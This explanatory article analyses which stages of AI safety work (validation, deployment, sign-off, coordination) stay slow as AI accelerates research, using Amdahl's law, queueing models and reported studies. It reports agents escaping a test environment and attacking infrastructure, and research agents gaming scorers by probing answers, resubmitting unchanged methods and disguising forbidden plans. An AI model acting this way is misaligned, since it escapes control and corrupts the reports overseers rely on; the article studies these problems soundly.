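# Which parts of AI safety and oversight work stay slow when AI speeds up research

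## The steps of safety work and what AI has sped up so far

AI safety work is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Part of it is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Another part is oversight, in which people or tools check, monitor and correct AI systems and the work they produce. For most of the field's history, people did all of this themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, now hand much of their coding, experimenting and analysis to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and work on a task for hours with little help. Both companies also want agents to do a large share of alignment research, from running experiments to proposing ideas, an approach usually called automated alignment research.

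Before a research result can protect anyone, somebody has to check it, put it into the systems that need it, get permission where the rules require it, and sometimes persuade competitors to do the same. It is an open question how much these steps speed up when research does. The answer depends on finding the bottleneck, the stage whose capacity or duration sets the pace of the whole process.

### One fix from start to finish

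Suppose a company learns that its model sometimes tells users it has run a test when it hasn't. People first have to decide to work on this fault before the others on their list. AI agents contribute less to this step than to later ones. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

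Next, researchers run experiments. They might change the training data, reward the model differently, or add a second model that checks the first one's claims against its logs. AI agents can already do much of this work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had set Claude to train other models autonomously to improve their scores on public benchmarks for common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

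A better benchmark score still needs validation, which means establishing that a result or safety claim is true and holds where people will use it. The model may have learned to behave well only when it detects a test, or the fix may work on a small model but less well on a large one. Something like this second problem happened with a supervision method that Claude agents worked out in April 2026. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports that the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

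If the fix survives, engineers deploy it to the systems that need it, a step that can stay incomplete for months. Anthropic first released models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on some of its traffic until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts that traffic at 133 million chats with contractors. Faster research on filters would not have put them on those chats, though more monitoring of the traffic might have caught the gap sooner.

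Safety work also requires sign-off, a decision by a person or body with the authority to approve, delay or refuse. Sign-off often involves outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, recorded its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, before release. It published them on 9 November, after drafting a summary, letting Anthropic review and edit the text, and approving the final wording (METR, 2026). Those 47 days covered several steps, so they don't measure how long the approval itself took, but they give a rough idea of the timescale.

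Some fixes also need rivals to act, because a company that slows its training to check for dishonesty may lose ground to one that does not. These fixes include coordination, which means getting several people or organisations to act on compatible terms.

OpenAI went through most of these steps in a hurry in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that its agents had escaped a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with heavy restrictions, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), most of the reinforcement learning on Astra, its newest class of model, was used to test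 the new safeguards until 6 August, while research teams rebuilt their workflows inside the hardened environment.

On 7 August, early signs of dangerous hacking ability in Astra led to further restrictions, and over the following week the computing power going to Astra fell by another 59.2%. Computing power going to the company's other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the restrictions mostly moved work from Astra to those models. A restriction at one company could also move work to its competitors.

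### Five limits and a sorting test

Five different things can hold up a piece of safety work.

- Cognitive labour is work made of thinking, writing, coding and analysis, which more or better AI can supply. It is the limit when nobody has yet had time to write the code or think the problem through.
- Validation is the limit when the work exists but nobody has good grounds to trust it.
- Deployment is the limit when people trust the fix and it has not yet reached the machines or users that need it.
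- Sign-off is the limit when everything is ready and someone with authority has still to decide.
- Coordination is the limit when one organisation acting alone would achieve little, or would pay too high a price for going first.

One task can involve several of these at once. A new monitoring tool may need more code, a trial on live traffic and a manager's approval in the same month, and writing the code faster doesn't speed up the trial or the approval.

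We can tell whether most steps will stay slow by asking how much sooner they would finish if a thousand capable AI researchers joined tomorrow, and what would still hold them up. A useful answer gives an amount of time and names a specific obstacle. The new researchers would add a lot of cognitive labour but no authority or computing power, and both experiments and validation need a lot of computing power.

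Writing an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or is inclined to do, is nearly all cognitive labour. A thousand capable researchers might finish in a day what takes a small team weeks. But when METR asked current models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Today's agents would speed up the coding and leave most of the design to people. Even with better agents, people would still have to wait to learn whether the test measures what its designers think it measures.

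Observing a model in use for six months has an elapsed-time limit, a minimum duration that extra thinking cannot shorten. The thousand researchers could read every log on the day it arrived and have the final analysis ready within the hour, but they could not make a problem that users first run into in month five appear any sooner. Researchers might find a substitute, such as simulated users or a much larger sample over a shorter period, but somebody would then have to establish that it catches what six months of real use would have caught. The most direct way to find out is to run both.

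AI could speed up only part of the process by which a regulator reaches a decision. Writing the company's application, reviewing it and exchanging technical questions are cognitive labour, so using AI on both sides could plausibly cut months to days. Officials would still have to choose to decide sooner. They might have to hold a consultation of fixed length, and they would need enough confidence in the evidence to take responsibility for the decision.

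### How much faster the research goes

Most of what AI has visibly sped up so far is cognitive labour, and the fullest public figures come from the companies themselves.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. In a March poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspected that this was also too high.

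Anthropic compares models more cleanly with a test it runs at each release. It gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends heavily on how much room there is to improve the starting code, and Anthropic warned against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Anthropic also set the goal and the scoring in advance, so the test doesn't cover choosing what is worth doing.

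The evidence on that choice is mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models to suggest the next step. A judge model that could see how the session turned out rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

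OpenAI's headline figure from September 2026 is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, many of them in parallel. The figure measures running time, so an agent that spends an afternoon making no progress adds as much to the total as one that spends it solving the problem. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these metrics because research has many potential bottlenecks.

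OpenAI published newer numbers on 18 November in its second *Research acceleration* post (2026). The post sorts the evidence into inputs, process and outputs, which is sensible because people often mistake an input, such as agent-hours, for an output. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents now complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

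METR's time horizon is an outside measure of what models can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, or increasing about eightfold a year. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes. By June 2026, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are largely software tasks with answers that a program can check. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that some capabilities were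 still improving exponentially. Models did less well on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America noted, for instance, that they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Controlled trials would normally settle how much of this is real, but they have had problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that in a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. When METR tried again with later tools, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR (2026) concluded in February that its estimate of the speedup was probably a lower bound. Self-reports seem to overestimate the speedup and trials seem to underestimate it, so the true figure could lie anywhere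 in a wide range between them.

### Output and progress

How much research does 8 times as much code buy? Kwa worked through the question in July 2026 with a production function, the economist's formula for how inputs combine into a product. In the simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's output is

Y = Cᵝ × N¹⁻ᵝ

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else the researcher produces (ideas, interpretation, writing), and β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If code grows by a factor M and everything else stays the same, output grows by Mᵝ. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. Eight times the code then gives √8, or 2.83 times the research output.

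Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily extra code can substitute for other work. It varies little because these assumptions also change how large a speed-up per hour of coding is needed to explain the eightfold rise. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their hours to other work, so the speed-up must have been enormous. If it is a good substitute, they will have spent more hours coding, so a modest speed-up would be enough.

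Other assumptions change the estimate more. It falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI helps less with high-stakes code than with other code, and to around 2 if AI-written code is also nearly twice as wordy as human code. It rises to 3.22 if AI makes non-coding work 1.3 times as productive. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagree.

The pace of research also depends on computing power, which experiments need. Kwa used a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace is proportional to researcher output to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, 2.83 times the researcher output gives 1.77 times the pace, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 gives about 1.66. For the pace to double, each researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much. Under this rule, an eightfold rise in code less than doubles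 the pace of research, even assuming all the extra code was worth writing.

This fits Anthropic's public statement in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version METR read, where its central estimate was just below 2x and it allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

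More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff, who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. The estimate is based on an index of benchmark performance that had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

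These findings call for caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against the view that capabilities research will soon stall for lack of something other than thinking. Davidson (2026) concludes more narrowly in *Updates from METR report* that more research labour has already brought a roughly twofold speed-up without running into a shortage of computing power, and that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views but leaves open a shortage later.

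The difference between 1.8 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities advance at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic nonetheless decided in November that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

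These estimates all concern what models can do, not how fast safety work gets done. Faster capability progress also makes a fixed delay matter more. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month observation period spans what used to be a year of progress, so the observed model falls further behind those in training.

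## How a slow step limits the speed of the whole process

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the time the rest takes limits how much faster the whole program can run. This limit, which can be calculated with a formula called Amdahl's law, applies to any series of steps when only some of them get faster.

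Suppose a process takes a total time T, and a fraction f of that time goes on work that AI can speed up. The remaining fraction, 1 − f, takes as long as before. If AI does its part of the work s times as fast, that part now takes fT/s, and the whole process takes

(1 − f)T + fT/s

The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time. T cancels out, which leaves

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f), which it cannot exceed however fast the AI becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI tools that write chip designs. If writing the design takes a fifth of the total time, a tool that writes 20 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast tool would make it 1.25 times as fast.

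### A 100-day project

In a hypothetical safety project, coding, experiments and analysis take 60 days, and review, outside testing and approval then take another 40. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the 60 days become 6 and the project takes 46 days instead of 100, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. If the research took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5 times.

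Suppose a project takes 60 days of research and 40 days of review, testing and approval, and AI speeds up only the research. Doubling the speed of the research saves 30 days, going from double to tenfold saves another 24, and any further speedup saves at most 6. At tenfold speed, the 40 slow days make up 87% of the project, so a manager who wants to save another ten days has to find at least four of them in review, testing and approval.

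The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the split between fast and slow work stays fixed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists the fixed split among the assumptions that no longer hold for computer hardware, and it may not hold for organisations either. Steps can also overlap, and *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that generating and checking at the same time can shorten a project even if the total work stays the same. But faster research leaves less time for this overlap. When the research took 60 days, reviewers could in principle have done all 40 days of their work alongside it. Once the research takes 6 days, working alongside it saves at most 6 days, although review and outside testing could still overlap with each other.

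### When work arrives faster than reviewers can clear it

Amdahl's law treats the 40 slow days as a constant, but review usually takes longer when reviewers have more to do. Suppose a review team can clear 10 items a week on average, items arrive at random, and some need much more attention than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time an item spends waiting and under review is

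W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of items the team can clear in a week and λ is the number that arrive. With 8 arrivals a week, the average is half a week. With 9.5 arrivals it is two weeks, so 19% more work makes every item take four times as long. This happens because random arrivals come in clumps. The team can't use a quiet Tuesday to review something that arrives on Friday, and a team with little slack takes a long time to clear a pile-up.

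At 20 arrivals a week, the average time per item keeps rising because the backlog grows by 10 items every week. After ten weeks, about 100 items are waiting, and a new one waits about ten weeks before anybody looks at it. The team finishes 10 items a week, only two more than when 8 were arriving, and each new item now takes about twenty times as long from arrival to completion.

More research output can therefore make each result reach users later. Suppose 10 of the 40 slow days in the 100-day project are spent waiting in a review queue shared with other projects. If AI speeds up all of those projects and arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a week, the wait grows from 10 days to 40. The project then takes 76 days instead of 46, which cancels most of the time saved by tenfold faster research. Reviewers could take urgent fixes first, but working out which fixes are urgent also takes time.

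Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck at the company, and that staff were coming up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. The code-hosting company GitHub received about a billion code changes in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Not all of those changes need careful human review, but the number of people who can provide it has certainly not grown as fast.

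### Using more of one input to make up for another

Organisations can sometimes make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. A team that cannot test a model on more users might study the logs of its existing users more closely. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0 the inputs only work in fixed proportions, so extra units of one are useless without more of the other. The Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa used for coding is the case where σ = 1.

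Let L be cognitive labour and V validation capacity, both set to 1 before AI, with equal weight. If σ = 0.5, output is

Y = 2LV / (L + V)

With V fixed at 1, ten times the labour raises output to 20/11, or 1.82. A hundred times the labour gives 1.98, and no amount gives more than 2. Other elasticities lead to very different results from the same extra labour:

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
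|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | no ceiling |

The ceiling rises from 2 to 16 as σ increases from 0.5 to 0.8, so two people who agree that validation is a bottleneck can expect very different futures if they disagree slightly about σ.

Code output at Anthropic gives some evidence on σ for coding and the rest of a researcher's work. It rose eightfold, but Kwa points out that it could at most have doubled if coding had taken half of researchers' time and the rest of their work were a strict bottleneck. If AI multiplies code output per hour by less than 23, and staff still spend more than 17% of their time coding, then σ is at least 0.5. This inference assumes that people write code because it is useful. It would be weaker if they write more code because coding has become more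 fun, a possibility Kwa also considers.

A researcher can often replace an hour of hard thought with five quick experiments, so σ for coding is plausibly fairly high. Validation is harder to replace, and formal approval is harder still. If a rule requires an outside test, extra analysis inside the company can't satisfy it, so σ for that step is close to zero.

### Ways around a slow step

People whose old work AI now does can move to the slow steps. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity that allows for this:

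R = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and computing power is unlimited. If AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 4 times the original capacity. That is twice the ceiling in the table because the staff who used to do the automated half now work on the other half. If σ is 0, the formula becomes 1/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's ceiling.

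In safety work, not everyone can move to the slow step. A programmer may become a good reviewer in a few months, but an AI company's employee cannot become an independent tester of its models, and hiring more programmers doesn't give a regulator more officials.

Organisations also shift effort towards work that has become faster. In computing, this idea goes back to Gustafson's law of 1988, which is based on the observation that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) accepts that AI agents let people tackle more routine problems in the same time, but argues that the novel parts of a task still have to wait for human judgement, so the novel fraction plays the role of 1 − f. A safety team could respond to faster coding by building ten monitoring tools instead of one. That might well improve safety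 if the ten tools together catch more problems than a single tool with ten times as much validation.

Running projects in parallel produces more results in the same time but doesn't shorten the wait for each one. A company that ran ten of the 100-day projects at once, each with its own reviewers, would finish all ten in 46 days. A project that builds on an earlier one's findings would still have to wait for them. If all ten projects shared a single review team, they would lengthen its queue.

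The objection I find hardest to dismiss, an economist might put it, is that nothing fixes the 40 days in place.

Companies and regulators chose most of these procedures and can change them. Halving the slow steps to 20 days would shorten the project to 26 days, a speed-up of 3.8 times, which faster research alone could not achieve. Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at finding and fixing their bottlenecks, and that this may become their most important skill. AI could help by designing better procedures and doing some of the checking.

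Someone would still have to show that the shorter procedure catches what the longer one caught. That takes time, but later projects can reuse the result, so a slow step that people can redesign is likely to delay work only for a while. Steps that depend on an outside body's consent or on waiting for real-world events will probably stay slow for longer.

### The dispute over AI 2027

Many of these arguments came up in 2025 in a dispute over AI 2027, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others of how AI might overtake people at AI research and then at everything else. The forecasters first estimated how long each step would take people without help from AI or growth in computing power: 3.4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, another 19 years to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 years to general superintelligence. They then estimated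 that AI would speed up the work 5 times with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman researcher, 250 times with a superintelligent one and 2,000 times with general superintelligence. With these speedups, more than a century of work would take a few years.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay from April 2025, objected that speed-ups this large need almost every activity to get faster. By Amdahl's formula, a 25-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 4% of the work stays at its old pace. The limit for a 2,000-fold speed-up is 0.05%. Building a model includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and the essay predicted that some of the work involved would be hard to automate.

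The forecasters had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but can't help run them, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law seems to cap the speed-up at 2, but progress could more than double if the AI picks much better experiments, because each one teaches the researchers more. This is a gap in the simple version of the argument, since Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work and good judgement reduces the work needed. The critic replied that research has too many parts for better choices in one of them to make up for slowness in all the others, and that skill at choosing experiments would probably arrive late.

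Another commenter asked, in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, whether AI might be strongest where people are slowest. In the commenter's example, 199 research activities take people a year each and one takes them 100 years. An AI that is half as good as people at some of the 199, but 100 times better at the slow one, could finish in 2 years what takes people 100. The critic replied that no single activity slows human AI research that much, and gave a different example in which AI provides no real help with 10 of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. At least 1% of the work then stays slow, so the speed-up is at most 100 times.

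Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research replied that the AIs at the later milestones also run much faster than people. If an AI only matches people at those 10 activities but works 30 times as fast, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. The critic answered that speed doesn't help if the AI's work is too poor to use. Greenblatt pointed out that the forecast's definition of a superhuman AI researcher rules this out, because the AI has to be at least competitive with people at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck.

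The critic accepted this. *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone arrives. The doubt is now about the time needed to reach the milestones, because an AI with no weak spots will take longer to build than one that is only very good at coding. The paper also raises the question of whether the speed-ups are possible with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, data and human experts. Greenblatt likewise thought computing power was the important limit, though he guessed that much better judgement could make a fixed amount of it more than 100 times as useful. He expected both smaller speed-ups and shorter human-only times than those in the forecast.

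The concession covers only part of safety work. Lifland explained that the milestones cover what researchers and engineers inside AI companies do to make AI better at AI research. One participant included safety evaluation and legal compliance in a list of the activities involved in building models, but suggested setting both aside when asking how fast a company could improve its models internally. An AI could meet the forecast's definition of a superhuman researcher while outside testing and approval still took as long as they do now.

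### How much labour it takes to double progress

Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much extra labour speeds up AI progress when computing power does not grow with it. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said that surveyed technical staff put their productivity gain at about 4 times on average. Anthropic estimated that this gain made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the gain needed to double the pace at about 5 times.

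Redwood's figure refers to serial labour acceleration. A company has a serial labour acceleration of 4 if AI assistance is as useful to it as having its employees do everything 4 times as fast without AI, including thinking and meetings. Speeding up employees 4 times helps much more than having 4 times as many, because the larger staff would have to divide up the work and coordinate.

The calculation has two steps. The first applies Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, to research on algorithms. With computing power unchanged, a labour acceleration of 4 makes this research about 2.15 times as fast. But Redwood attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which extra labour does not speed up. Overall progress is then

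⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ = 1.75 times as fast

For overall progress to go twice as fast, research on algorithms has to go 2.5 times as fast, which requires speeding up labour by a factor of about 5.3. Kwa's estimate of the required factor is lower, about 3.5, because it leaves out the second step.

The exponents are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Redwood also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and the same calculation then gives requirements of about 3.7 and 21 respectively. By Redwood's account, a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, implies about 8. All three figures are well below 40.

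Part of the gap may come from what each side counts. Anthropic stressed that promising ideas need testing at scale, which takes computing power, and that research effort has diminishing returns. Redwood left diminishing returns out of its calculation. The survey answers may also measure something looser than serial labour acceleration, which Redwood guessed was about 1.55 at Anthropic at the time. By Redwood's formula, that would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. If staff report 4 when serial labour acceleration is 1.55, a survey answer of 40 could correspond to a much smaller serial acceleration, and the two requirements would be closer than they look.

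Later evidence seems to favour the lower requirement. METR roughly estimated in October that Anthropic's pace had already about doubled, mostly because of AI, and nobody has reported a productivity gain close to 40-fold.

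## Safety tasks that AI research agents already speed up

In two 2026 studies, researchers working with Anthropic chose safety problems limited mainly by cognitive labour and gave them to teams of Claude agents. The agents did very well in both studies, and much of their success came from how the researchers set up the problems.

### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor. They train a stronger model on the weak model's labels, which contain many mistakes, and want the stronger model to outperform the weak one.

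In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chat replies. The score, called performance gap recovered, has a floor and a ceiling:

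PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student that was right 70% of the time would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents then worked on the same problem, each in its own workspace, with a shared forum for findings and a shared store of code. A remote server held the correct answers and scored any predictions the agents sent it. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training examples or using interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings. The agents chose every experiment after that. They reached 0.97 in five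 days, with 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The contest was uneven because the people tuned four known methods, while the agents could try anything and submit as many answers as they liked to the same test set. Some agents abused this by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a maths version of the task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified the cheats they found. They had worked hard to make the task resistant to cheating, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

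Results on new datasets are a better test than the 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where it still did about twice as well as the human-tuned methods. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and made the student worse on code. The researchers also tried one method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they read the larger model's preferences too crudely, so this one failure is weak evidence about the agents' other methods, but it does show that somebody still has to adapt a method to a real system.

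People also did work that the headline comparison leaves out. They built the datasets and the scoring, and they chose the problem, which Anthropic called "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. They also supplied the vague starting points. Without these, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. More detailed guidance, which prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, made the results worse because the agents could no longer run a small test of a doubtful idea before committing to it.

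The agents still appear to save human labour. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them themselves.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy, leaks of private information and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce each fault by retraining a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

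Four agents began by surveying the literature. Five others then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, picked a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. A monitoring model checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model and posted the result to a shared leaderboard. The agents repeated this cycle until the scores stopped rising, for up to 48 hours.

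Each fault had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which made it hard to do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others. For example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

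The agents made progress on all ten faults, but the amount varied widely. In an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

A high score on a benchmark can come from training to that benchmark, so Chen and colleagues looked for gains elsewhere. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the leading method beat the untrained model for every fault. The gains also held on larger models, which were 4.5 times the size for deception and between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size for the other faults. The researchers also audited the retrained models with Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations and looks for bad behaviour. The retrained models did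 better for almost every fault and length of conversation. This is the most convincing of the checks because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, although the researchers ran the audit themselves.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, averaging 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the chosen method is. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, though a second attempt might have fixed some of these failures.

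The experiment therefore shows what cheap repetition can do, but not that the agents have better ideas than the researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that starting points mattered a great deal, but the later agents used a newer model and had a literature survey to read, so they may have needed less help.

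Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the excluded attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers noted that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

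A smaller trial came closer to real safety training. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on the Petri audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4, but the agent was now optimising for the Petri score, so the audit no longer provided an independent check.

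### Why these tasks were easy to speed up

Four conditions helped the agents in both studies: experiments required few resources, the scoring method was fixed in advance, feedback came quickly, and failed attempts did little harm.

The first and third conditions let an agent make up for weak judgement by making many attempts. When a training run takes 30 minutes, it hardly matters if most methods fail. If each experiment took two weeks, running 150 of them one after another would take almost six years, and running them in parallel would need far more computing power. The agents could use the fixed score to see which attempts to build on. A bad attempt produced only a small model that nobody used, so the researchers could let the agents fail freely. They could not have done so if the task had been setting permissions for agents working on live systems.

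Even familiar faults can be slow to study. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Alignment research could then progress more slowly than capabilities research, which often gets quicker feedback.
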